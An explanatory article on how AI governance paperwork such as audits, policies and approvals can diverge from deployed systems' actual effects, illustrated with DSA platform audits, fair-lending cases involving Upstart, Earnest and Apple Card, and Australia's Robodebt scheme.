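# When AI governance paperwork diverges from how deployed models behave

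## What governance documents certify, and where a system can depart from them

In its *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024), issued that September, the accounting firm Ernst & Young concluded that YouTube had complied with the European Union's Digital Services Act except in certain listed respects. The firm declined in the same report to give any assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of YouTube's algorithms.

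AI governance is the set of rules and practices by which organisations decide how to build, buy and run AI systems. Much of it consists of governance documents, meaning the policies, risk assessments, audit reports, approvals and public commitments that set out how an organisation intends to build and run a system. For example, a bank writes a policy on statistical models, a ministry files a risk assessment before it automates a benefit, and an AI developer publishes commitments about how it will test its next model. How a system affects people once it is in use has to be measured separately.

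### From a principle to a person

Several steps separate a principle from its effect on people, and any one can fail even if the others work. A hypothetical bank, for example, might use a model to spot fraudulent payments and freeze the accounts the model flags.

| Link | At the bank | Evidence that the link holds |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | The board declares that the bank treats customers fairly | A definition of unfair treatment precise enough for a measurement to contradict it |
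| Written policy | Staff may freeze an account only on good grounds, and must lift a mistaken freeze quickly | A named owner, thresholds and deadlines |
| Control | An analyst reviews every freeze within a day | Logs of how long each review took and how often the analyst overruled the model |
| Test | Engineers run the model on last year's payments | The results, with error rates for each group of customers and a description of the data |
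| Approval | A risk committee signs off the model | A record of the exact version, threshold and use that the committee approved, and of the results it saw |
| Live system | The model runs on today's payments | Proof that the running version matches the approved one, and fresh measurements of what it flags |
| Effect on people | Some customers cannot pay their rent | Records of whose accounts the bank froze, for how long, and how many of those customers had done nothing wrong |

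A reader can check the top rows in an afternoon using only the documents, but failures still occur there. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (2026) examined whether universities' AI policies form an intact chain of response as the technology becomes more capable. The policies were fairly coherent on values and never directly in conflict, yet almost three-quarters of the cases were indeterminate. Policies that agreed on ethics did not reliably name an owner or set out a procedure, safeguards and a review. The study covered only texts, so it cannot show how any university behaved, but it suggests that many of these elements are missing before anyone switches a system on.

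Turning a principle into a test takes deliberate work. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) proposes a method for social media. It breaks an abstract risk, such as harm to mental well-being, into a scenario with an affected person (a young adult in a personal crisis), a harm (far too much content about self-harm), a part of the platform (the recommender system behind the timeline) and a wider consequence (more mental health crises among young adults). An auditor can design a measurement for a scenario this specific. For the bank, the scenario might be that honest customers who send money abroad every month lose access to their accounts more often than other honest customers.

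### Two kinds of audit, and some terms

"Audit" can refer to two quite different activities. One of them, the process audit, checks whether an organisation has documented procedures and controls, without measuring what the system does. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to financial reporting and IT controls. The auditor inspects records, watches staff carry out a procedure, interviews managers, asks third parties for confirmation and sometimes repeats a procedure to see whether it works as documented. This is reasonable for a ledger or an approval workflow, because a control that works today will normally work tomorrow unless someone changes it.

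A behavioural check feeds a system inputs, or observes it in use, and measures what it does. Solarova and colleagues distinguish verifying what systems are designed to do from observing what they actually do. At the bank, a process auditor would confirm that the review rule exists and that analysts signed the log. Someone running a behavioural check would give the model thousands of payments that differ only in their destination and count the freezes. The process auditor's closest technique is re-performance, but the auditor usually repeats a control rather than testing the model's own decisions.

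Some of the best evidence is a by-product of ordinary operation. Outcome data record what a system decided for real people and whether those decisions proved right. For the bank, this means a list of frozen accounts with the result of each fraud investigation. Such a list would reveal the false positives, the people or items a system flags wrongly, which can be surprisingly numerous. Suppose the bank has a million customers, of whom 1,000 commit fraud, and the model flags 90% of the fraudsters and 1% of everybody else. It then freezes 900 accounts rightly and 9,990 wrongly, so about eleven in every twelve frozen accounts belong to honest people. The model has still classified 99% of customers correctly, and a risk assessment could accurately report that figure without mentioning the wrongly frozen accounts.

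Errors may also affect some groups more than others. Suppose the model treats regular transfers abroad as a warning sign. It has no data on customers' national origin, but immigrants send money abroad more often than other people. The transfers are therefore a proxy variable, an input that is not itself a protected characteristic but is correlated with one. If immigrants then lose access to their accounts more often, the result is disparate impact, meaning that a rule that does not mention a protected group produces unequal results for it. Whether a particular disparity breaks the law depends on the jurisdiction and the reasons for the rule.

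Before adopting the model everywhere, the bank could run a pilot, using the model on real payments for a limited period and measuring the results. A pilot is slower than a test on old records, and it exposes some customers to the system's mistakes. But it produces outcome data before the bank commits to full adoption, and unlike a test on old records, it shows how analysts and customers respond to a real freeze.

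### Five ways the chain breaks

Five kinds of departure from governance documents matter most for the cases in lending, welfare administration and recommender systems, and for judging whether AI developers' safety frameworks have the same weakness.

1. Nobody tested the property that did the harm. The bank measured how much fraud the model catches and never counted the honest customers it locks out.
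2. The approval did not cover the rule that did the harm. The committee signed off the model's risk score, say, and a product team later decided how high a score triggers a freeze.
3. The test population differed from the real one. Engineers tried the model on salaried customers with long account histories, and the bank then applied it to students and recent arrivals, whose payments look different.
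4. The auditor checked procedures only, so a sound review process earned a clean report whatever the model was doing.
5. The system changed after the check, or ran in a setting that the documents did not cover.

This last kind of change can happen quickly. Solarova and colleagues point out that recommender systems keep learning from new data, so an audit finding may no longer describe the system days or weeks later. The setting can also change while the software stays the same. In the university study, existing rules often dealt with work that a student had generated with AI. They assumed that the student was the one taking part, which is not true when an AI agent attends a class in the student's place.

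The right remedy depends on which break occurred. More testing would not have helped a committee that never saw the freezing rule, and a stricter approval process does little for a bank whose model retrained itself after approval. An untested property is probably the hardest of the five breaks to notice from the file, because every test in the file may be sound.

### Why paper and practice part

Sociologists described this gap long before AI policies existed. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt formal structure (departments, policies, programmes, procedures) partly because law, the professions and public opinion treat it as proper. Having the expected procedure brings legitimacy, which in turn brings resources and better odds of survival, whether or not the procedure works. They wrote that using accepted techniques "displays responsibility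 and avoids claims of negligence." The prevailing theory held that organisations adopt formal structure because it coordinates complicated work well, but researchers who looked inside organisations kept finding broken rules, decisions that nobody implemented and inspections too vague to coordinate much.

General rules often fit particular work badly. An organisation that enforced them strictly would hinder its own work, and the paper argues that one that inspected itself closely would merely create a public record of its inefficiency and inconsistency. Organisations therefore decouple their formal structure from daily activity while keeping the structure in place. They delegate the work to professionals, state goals vaguely and let performance data drop out of view. In one of the paper's examples, hospitals treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore information on cure rates.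 A "logic of confidence", the shared good-faith assumption that everyone is doing their job, sustains the arrangement.

This theory predicts that outcome data will be missing, because measuring outcomes would expose the gap between the paperwork and the system's behavior. It also suggests that the gap should be widest where results are hard to inspect. Meyer and Rowan observed that customers and governments can inspect and discredit a car much more easily than a high school graduate. A system that sorts people seems closer to the school than to the car factory, because a customer whose account is frozen sees only that decision and not the pattern across customers.

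How far this carries over to AI remains uncertain. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) applies Meyer and Rowan directly. It proposes that regulatory pressure is associated with growth in ethics committees, governance roles and audit procedures, which make an organisation's governance more visible without a proportionate gain in operational control, but it leaves this for others to test. A gap between policy and practice also does not prove bad faith. In *Faking it or muddling through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews and found that firms under identical pressures separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where the response developed locally, without coordination across the firm, it could be intentional or could emerge without intent.

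A company can follow its policy faithfully and still miss the policy's purpose. Bromley and Powell (2012) distinguished this problem from the familiar gap between policy and practice in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, and researchers now call it means–ends decoupling. The bank's analysts might review every freeze on time and correct nothing, because their screens show only the model's score. A process audit would still find full compliance. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024), which concerns corporate social responsibility, urges researchers to shift their focus from whether companies carry out their activities to how those activities affect society and the environment, which corresponds to the bottom row of the table.

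Meyer and Rowan help to explain why an organisation might avoid measuring itself. Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, is more useful on why an outside auditor, paid to be sceptical, might not measure it either. In *The Audit Society* (1997), Power described how auditing spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching, technology and the environment. He traced this spread to political demands for accountability and control. Organisations responded by putting their performance into auditable forms, while the public came to expect more of audits than they could deliver.

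The rise of internal control systems, the rules and checks by which managers supervise their own organisation, is central to Power's account. *The Internal Control Explosion*, an article in the *International Journal of Auditing*, summarises the change as a shift from auditing outcomes to auditing systems, and adds that, according to Power, practitioners were often confused about what an effective internal control is. Auditing systems is practical because nobody can re-examine every transaction in a large firm. For AI, however, the phrase "auditing systems" is ambiguous, because an auditor can examine the management system thoroughly without examining the AI system at all. Power wrote in The Independent that audits offer a "comforting illusion" that things which may be beyond control can still be understood and managed.

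In *The audit society - second thoughts*, Power (2000) later accepted that many of the book's claims needed more empirical support, and that researchers had not yet shown that the growth in auditing was more than a British phenomenon. His work is better read as an account of how an audit can miss what matters than as evidence of how often this happens.

### What the paperwork is good for

There is still a serious case for governance documents, partly because they can establish who is responsible. A behavioural check may show that a system harms people without showing whose job it was to prevent the harm. In the report they attached to the YouTube audit, Google Ireland's managers declared themselves solely responsible for the processes and controls by which YouTube complies with the Digital Services Act, and a regulator can hold them to that. Solarova and colleagues want far more behavioural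 testing, but they still regard traditional audits as essential for security practices, organisational measures and governance structures, which tests of an algorithm's behaviour cannot assess.

Governance documents also provide a record that other people can later compare with the system's behavior. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) severely criticizes the first audits under the Digital Services Act but finds some of their disclosures useful. For example, the audits revealed that Facebook interprets "timely" handling of complaints as 72 hours. They also revealed that it treats users as frequent posters of illegal content starting at seven infringements in a year, when it blocks them for 24 hours. Holznagel considers this second benchmark surprisingly generous to offenders. Because these figures are now public, critics can dispute them and testers can check whether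 Facebook follows them.

Auditors occasionally make damaging criticisms public. The consultancy FTI Consulting, which carried out the first audit of the social network X, wrote that it had seen no evidence of robust and effective risk assessments there. This was an auditor's opinion, not a regulator's finding. According to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, X responded by hiring a different auditor instead of working through the recommendations.

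In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) introduced a searchable library of the platforms' filings, which makes it much easier to compare them from year to year. They also cautioned that the documents do not address whether companies are keeping users safe. One filing came from Pornhub, which had again refused to introduce site-wide age verification, arguing that it would push people towards less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected that reasoning and rated the company non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year running.

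## Lending: models that omit race and sex and can still produce unequal results

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has barred American lenders from basing credit decisions on race, sex, age, national origin and several other characteristics. A lender can leave all of these out of its underwriting model, the program that decides who gets a loan and at what price. An auditor can confirm the omission by reading the list of inputs, but the model may still produce unequal results across groups.

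### How a school's default rate can stand in for race

The Cohort Default Rate is the rate at which a school's students default on their student loans. Some lenders have fed it into their models, where it can act as a proxy variable in the following way:

1. The lender trains a model on old loans. The inputs include income, debts, credit history and the default rate of each borrower's school, but not race.
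2. In the old data, borrowers from schools with high default rates repaid less often, so the model learns to mark such applicants down.
3. Black and Hispanic students attend those schools more often than white students do.
4. An applicant from such a school gets a worse score than an applicant with identical finances from another school, because of how other people repaid their loans.
5. A larger share of Black and Hispanic applicants bear this penalty, so fewer of them get loans, or they pay more.

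Suppose half of a lender's Black applicants and a fifth of its white applicants went to schools with high default rates. The lender approves 50% of applicants from those schools and 80% of applicants from other schools, regardless of race. It therefore approves 65% of its Black applicants and 74% of its white applicants.

Testers usually summarise such a gap with the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by another's. Here it is 65 ÷ 74, or about 0.88. Under a common rule of thumb that US regulators developed for hiring, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign. Some testers of credit models use a stricter threshold of 0.90.

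Real figures are rarely public, but a few came out in 2020, when Democratic senators asked six companies how they used education data. Their review, the U.S. Senate's *Use of Educational Data to Make Credit Determinations*, includes a letter from the student lender Earnest. For one of its refinancing products, Earnest approved 64.2% of applicants from schools with many minority students and 73.5% of applicants from other schools, a ratio of 0.87. The figures compare types of school, not applicants' races, and Earnest attributed the gap to applicants' incomes and credit records.

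US law has traditionally separated discrimination into disparate treatment, which is intentional, and disparate impact, which needs no intent. Disparate treatment includes using a "close proxy", an input that predicts repayment solely or largely because it is correlated with a protected characteristic. A school's default rate might not count as a close proxy, if it helps predict repayment in its own right, but could still produce a disparate impact. A lender that checks its inputs one by one for close proxies can therefore miss disparate impact.

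According to the U.S. Senate review, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) warned in 2012 that using the Cohort Default Rate could make credit harder to get and more expensive for minority students. In 2014 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank regulator, took action against Sallie Mae Bank over its use of the rate in pricing. Yet in 2020 one of the six companies, Climb Credit, told the senators that it had never tested its lending for disparate impact and thought such testing unwarranted. Another, College Ave, said it reviewed its variables, conducted audits and trained staff annually, but did not mention comparing approval rates between groups.

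### Upstart: a regulator's letter and a fictional graduate

Upstart runs a platform that assesses borrowers for banks and investors, using machine learning and information about applicants' education as well as their credit histories. In September 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued its first "no-action letter" to Upstart. The letter stated only that bureau staff had no present intention of recommending action against the company under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In an appendix, D'Angelo (2017), the official who signed the letter, reserved the bureau's right to investigate whether Upstart was keeping to its terms. The CFPB also required the company to report regularly on its lending.

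Those reports did contain a behavioural check. According to the Chicago Fed's *Recent Fair Lending Developments*, Upstart compared its model's results with those of a hypothetical model that used traditional credit data and no machine learning. This comparison can show that a new model approves more people but can miss a gap between groups. If a traditional model approves 50% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, and a new one approves 70% and 56%, both groups are better off and the adverse impact ratio is still 0.80.

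The Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, ran a different test, which needed no access to the company's data. It was a paired-applicant test, in which testers submit applications that are identical except for one feature. The group applied for dozens of loans as the same 24-year-old man, according to KPBS (2020), and changed only his college. He lived in New York City, worked as an analyst, earned $50,000 a year, had $5,000 in savings and wanted to refinance $30,000 of student debt. The Student Borrower Protection Center's *Educational Redlining* (2020) gives these quotes for a five-year loan:

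| College | Annual percentage rate | Origination fee | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York University | 16.34% | $1,231 | $42,288 |
| New Mexico State University, a Hispanic-serving institution | 19.23% | $1,862 | $44,011 |
| Howard University, a historically Black university | 21.29% | $1,960 | $45,785 |

The Howard graduate would pay about $3,500 more than the New York University graduate, though over three years the difference was under $600. Everything else was the same, so the college must have caused the difference. The test cannot show how Upstart's real Black applicants fared overall, because it used one invented man and other inputs might have offset the college's effect for other people.

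Upstart disputed the Center's conclusions, arguing that its model approved more minority borrowers than a traditional one would. But the U.S. Senate review found that Upstart had not contested the example of the two graduates. The review also described a likely cause, which was that Upstart sorted schools into eight groups by the average test scores of their incoming students and used the group as an input. The senators urged the bureau to end the no-action letter, but the bureau later issued a second one, which Cadwalader's *CFPB Issues No-Action Letter to Lending Platform's AI-Driven Underwriting Model* describes as covering the same kind of automated underwriting.

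Anyone with a web browser could have run the paired test once Upstart's rate tool was public. The bureau was also well placed to ask for the missing comparison between groups because it was already receiving data from the company.

### What the monitor found

In December 2020 Upstart agreed with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor to assess the lending outcomes of Upstart's model (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020). This gave the firm far better access than outsiders normally get.

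By then Upstart had changed the model to group schools by graduates' average income instead of test scores. It also adjusted the figures so that minority-serving institutions and other schools came out equal on average. It counted a school as minority-serving only if at least 80% of its students belonged to one racial group. Howard meets that definition, but by the Center's figures New Mexico State does not, so the adjustment would not have covered one of the two minority-serving schools in the table.

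The monitor's third report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), found no quantitative evidence that individual inputs acted as close proxies for race, national origin, sex or age, but its method could not examine the combinations of inputs that a machine-learning model forms internally. Differences in interest rates between groups fell below the monitor's threshold for concern. However, the adverse impact ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in data from 2021 and early 2022, and the monitor attributed the gap in the 2021 data mainly to Upstart's model rather than the banks' own criteria. The exact ratios are confidential.

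The advocacy group had found a difference in price, and the monitor found a difference in approvals. Both findings can be true, because the two tests measured different things and the model had changed in between. The monitor took no position on the earlier study. It also stressed that a disparity does not establish a violation and that such gaps are common in credit models. In a reply reported in National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*, Upstart called the gap an industry-wide problem rooted in decades of racial inequality and described its model as among the fairest on the market.

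### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Under the traditional legal test, a disparity leads to two further questions: whether the model serves a legitimate business need, and whether another model could serve that need with less effect on the disadvantaged group. The monitor assumed that predicting repayment was a legitimate need and went looking for alternatives:

1. It measured approval rates by group, without adjusting for credit history, because even a legitimate criterion might have a fairer substitute. It continued only if the gap was statistically significant and the ratio was below 0.90.
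2. It generated many candidate models by removing different combinations of inputs and changing the settings that govern training.
3. It trained each candidate and measured both its accuracy and its adverse impact ratios.
4. It rejected candidates that were meaningfully less accurate, failed ordinary validation or created a serious new disparity for another protected group.

The fourth step requires a decision about how much accuracy a lender should be willing to lose. To set a limit, the monitor looked at how much the accuracy of Upstart's existing model varied when the company tested it on different portions of its data. On Upstart's own error measure, for which a higher number is worse, there was a 68% chance that the model's average would fall within 10 points of the reported figure. The monitor therefore treated any alternative within 10 points as good enough. Two candidates illustrate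 the choice:

| Compared with Upstart's existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Added prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Within the 10-point limit | Yes | No |
| Adverse impact ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, at 0.90 or above |
| Loans that applicants accept | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

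The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, which predicted default alone as well as the existing model did. (Upstart's error measure also covers the risk of early repayment, which costs investors interest.) But Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor recommended the search procedure instead of a particular replacement. The profit estimates are uncertain because they assume that the existing model's predictions are correct.

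Another experiment suggested that small losses of accuracy might not last. An alternative that was 8.9 points worse on loans from the training period was only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, and it beat the original on two of five portions of that later data. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the monitor had used later data to choose which inputs to remove.

All of these models are also limited because Upstart has repayment records only for people who received loans, so nobody knows how many rejected applicants would have repaid. If an earlier model wrongly rejected reliable borrowers, the mistake would not show up in the outcome data used to train later models.

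### The dispute over accuracy

Upstart accepted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold and enhanced disparate-impact testing before every model update, but rejected the 10-point limit. Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), records that the two sides never resolved this disagreement.

Upstart preferred to run both models on the same portions of data and measure the difference directly. Suppose the existing model's error varies by 10 points from one portion to the next, but an alternative's error is 5 points higher on every portion. Upstart would conclude that the alternative is less accurate. The monitor would reply that the company already tolerates larger swings, so the loss is unlikely to matter in practice.

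Upstart's method is the statistically better way to test whether one model is more accurate than another, but it doesn't determine how much accuracy a company should give up for a fairer result. Some lenders set an explicit limit, such as a 5% fall in an accuracy measure. Upstart argued that it could not do the same because its business depends on offering investors the most accurate predictions possible. The estimated fall in investors' profits gives that argument some support, and the monitor accepted that a court might side with the company.

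Developers normally tune a model to be as accurate as possible, so fairer alternatives will often be slightly less accurate. A lender that accepts no loss of accuracy will rarely adopt one, however thoroughly it searches. Relman Colfax, the monitor, warned that in this case "even an elaborate model testing protocol risks simply becoming window-dressing." Upstart maintained that its stricter rule could still reduce disparities substantially, a claim the monitor had not verified when its work ended in March 2024.

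A company can run a sound behavioural test before every update and file the results, but almost never change the model because of them. This is a different failure from having no behavioural test. To judge such a test, an outsider needs to know the company's rule for acting on the results and how often it has acted.

### Earnest: allegations of missing tests and missing policies

In July 2025 Earnest, the lender whose approval rates appear above, agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations that closely match the mechanism described earlier. According to *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025), the state alleged that Earnest used the Cohort Default Rate in the model for one of its products, and that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be penalised in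 approvals and loan terms. The state also alleged that Earnest failed to test its models for disparate impact, trained them on arbitrary human decisions and used a "knockout rule" that automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status. According to *Disparate Impact Lives* (Gray, Hall and colleagues, 2025), the rule applied to anyone without at least a green card.

These remain allegations. The settlement resolved them without a trial, so no court decided whether they were true.

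In its March 2020 letter to the senators, Earnest cited a Fair Lending Policy, a Fair Lending Program and a team of compliance professionals who checked transactions for signs of discrimination. But Massachusetts also alleged that Earnest had failed to implement policies and procedures for complying with fair lending law. If that is right, the paperwork was deficient too, and Earnest is not a clear example of good documents concealing a bad model. The letter and the allegations may also concern different products or periods.

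To address both problems, the settlement requires Earnest to write policies for its use of AI, set up an internal team to oversee its algorithms and test all of its AI underwriting models for fair lending. Earnest may no longer use the Cohort Default Rate or a school's rank, or automatically reject non-citizens before underwriting. The company could have run the central test before it launched the product, by estimating applicants' race and comparing approval rates with and without the school's default rate. The bureau had already identified that variable in its 2012 warning.

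### Apple Card: no discrimination found, but other failures

Many people strongly suspected that the Apple Card discriminated against women, but a careful test did not confirm it. Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched the credit card in August 2019, and Goldman was responsible for credit decisions. That November, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the bank had offered him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. Other customers, including one of Apple's co-founders, reported similar gaps.

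The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated and published its findings in *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). It found that Goldman had a programme to ensure that its policy and statistical model did not consider prohibited characteristics or produce disparate impacts. The department then checked the model's decisions using data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, from the card's launch until the first complaints. Its analysts used regression to compare women and men while holding factors such as income and credit score constant. The department concluded that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and it found no unlawful discrimination. The spouses who complained typically had different credit scores. In some couples, for instance, only one partner's name was on the mortgage.

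This finding was final and rested on much better evidence than the tweets, but it answered a narrower question than the monitor asked at Upstart. The monitor deliberately did not adjust for credit history when it first measured disparities. If women have shorter credit histories because of past arrangements within families, a regression that holds credit history constant will not count the resulting difference as unequal treatment. Neither approach is simply a mistake, and the choice between fairness measures also arises outside lending.

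The finding also applied only to credit decisions. In 2024 the federal bureau penalised both companies for what happened to customers after they received the card. *Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra* reports that Apple failed to pass tens of thousands of disputed charges to Goldman, and that Goldman mishandled many of those it received. The bureau also concluded that the companies had misled customers about interest-free payments. It ordered Apple to pay a $25 million penalty, and Goldman to pay a $45 million penalty and at least $19.8 million to customers.

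New York's regression could not have revealed any of this, because a dataset of credit applications contains no disputes. A simple test before the launch, such as submitting sample disputes through Apple's system and counting how many reached the bank, might have revealed it. But the lack of testing was probably not the main problem. According to Chopra, Goldman's board had heard that key systems were not ready and went ahead anyway. Goldman's contract allowed Apple to charge it $25 million for every 90 days of delay.

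### US credit discrimination law in late 2026

The federal rules that gave lenders a legal reason to look for fairer models changed in April 2026, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a revision of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The revision removed references to disparate impact, also known as the "effects test". According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026), the new text states that the Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) notes that the bureau had never taken this position before, and that most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change.

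The revised rule took effect on 21 July 2026. The bureau had already told Congress that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). In August, the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

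Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The first was filed in May, and its plaintiffs include BLDS, a consultancy that worked on the Upstart monitorship (National Fair Housing Alliance, *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026). According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), they did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and written arguments continue until 12 January 2027. The blog expects the losing side to appeal and says the Supreme Court may well agree with the bureau. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group filed the second on 29 October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

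Intentional discrimination, including the use of close proxies, is still illegal under the Act. Disparate-impact liability also still exists under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, and Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) advises lenders not to abandon their testing. But the Fair Housing Act concerns housing, so it offers little help to people seeking ordinary personal or student loans like those Upstart and Earnest handle. Their protection from unintentional discrimination by a model now depends largely on the laws of the state where they live.

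State rules are also being challenged. In September, the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious decisions that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

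## Welfare automation: official approval of a wrong calculation, and human review in name only

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used an automated calculation to demand money from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients, often money they did not owe. The scheme, known as Robodebt, used a fixed rule that anyone could work out by hand, not a learned model. It is relevant here because officials approved it, defended it and obtained a favourable report on it while its central calculation was wrong. An error in a learned model would have been much harder to see. The royal commission (a formal public inquiry) that investigated the scheme warned that "more sophisticated AI and automation" could do even more damage, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*.

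### How averaging created debts

Australian law ties a person's benefit to the income they actually receive each fortnight, so that help arrives when they need it. But the tax office held only a total from each employer, often for a whole year. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces the Commission's overview, explains how the scheme turned one into the other:

1. A program compared the employer's total with the income the person had declared to the welfare agency.
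2. If the two differed, the agency wrote to the person and told them to explain the difference online.
3. If the person did not reply, or confirmed the employer's figure, the program spread that figure evenly over the fortnights in the period.
4. Where the averaged income was high enough to reduce the person's benefit, the program treated the difference as a debt. The agency could add a 10% penalty.

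For example, a person might have no work for 20 fortnights of the year, claim benefits and truthfully declare no income. They then find a job, stop claiming and earn A$5,200 in each of the remaining six fortnights. The employer reports A$31,200, and the program divides that total by 26.

| Per fortnight | 20 fortnights on benefits | 6 fortnights in work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$0 | A$5,200 |
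| Income after averaging | A$1,200 | A$1,200 |
| Apparent undeclared income | A$1,200 | None, because the person claimed nothing |

The program therefore counts A$24,000 of undeclared income over 20 fortnights in which the person claimed honestly. In a simplified example, the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. Someone earning A$1,200 a fortnight would be entitled to only A$100, so the program calculates an overpayment of A$500 for each fortnight. The total is A$10,000, or A$11,000 with the penalty, although the person owes nothing.

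Averaging works for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but fails for casual and seasonal workers, who are especially likely to need benefits for part of a year. The annual total and the division in the example are both correct, so an auditor who traced the figure from the tax office to the debt notice would have found nothing wrong with the data or the software.

### How the scheme kept its official standing

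The Department of Human Services, which ran welfare payments, devised Robodebt. The Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy behind those payments. In late 2014, before the scheme began, Social Services' lawyers advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, and the department's policy advice warned that the resulting debts might be wrong.

In February 2015 Human Services told the two responsible ministers in a briefing that Social Services believed the plan would need new legislation. One of the ministers, Scott Morrison, agreed that the departments should develop the plan and work on the necessary legal changes. But the proposal that went to Cabinet the following month stated that no legislation was required, and it falsely said that the government would assess income in the same way as before. It did not mention averaging, so Cabinet approved the scheme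 without seeing the rule that caused the harm. An honest proposal would have been hard to pass, because Parliament would have had to retrospectively change the basis on which people had received benefits years earlier.

In Human Services' 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could have expected averaging to settle most cases. It launched the full online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilots, and went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

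By then the press was running many stories about wrong debts, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, was examining the scheme. Social Services sent the Ombudsman new advice from an in-house lawyer, which accepted averaging "as a last resort" but cited no legislation or case law. The department handed over the 2014 advice only when the Ombudsman pressed for it. Senior officials explained the contradiction by claiming that Human Services had since changed the process to let people correct the figures, but the plan had always included that opportunity.

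The Ombudsman's April 2017 report criticised many technical problems, but after examining the business rules, it concluded that they reflected the law and that the system raised accurate debts based on the information available to it. That qualification is crucial because the program often had only an annual total. Ministers and officials later cited the report as proof that Robodebt was lawful.

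More warnings came from members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, who set aside individual debts because averaging alone could not prove them. Human Services corrected those cases but otherwise ignored the rulings, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish them. In August 2018 a law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, but officials never had the advice finalised. The government changed course only after two recipients went to the Federal Court. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that averaged data could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady income, and in November the court made a similar declaration.

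The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. Counts of the people affected vary. *Accountability and justice*, a 2022 Australian Senate committee report that called for a royal commission, put the number of people with unlawful debts at about 433,000. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims.

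The Royal Commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published its final findings in March 2026. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of them, both officials, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled Social Services staff while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The report cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct. The agency made these findings on the balance of probabilities and did not refer the two officials to prosecutors because there was too little admissible evidence.

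### Recomputing a random sample

Human Services could have found the error during the 2015 pilots by recomputing a small random sample of debts from payslips:

1. Draw 100 cases at random from all those in which the program has calculated a debt, including people who never replied.
2. Obtain payslips or fortnightly pay records from the person or the employer.
3. Work out the benefit due for each fortnight under the law, and compare the resulting debt with the program's.
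4. Report how many debts were wrong and by how much, and count separately the cases that nobody could resolve.

In the example above, six payslips and proof of when the job started would have reduced a A$10,000 debt to zero. A small random sample is enough to reveal errors when they are common. If one debt in ten is wrong, the chance that 50 random cases include no wrong debt is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. If half of all debts are wrong, a sample of 100 will usually put the error rate between 40% and 60%. That range is wide, but any rate within it would be a good reason to stop a launch.

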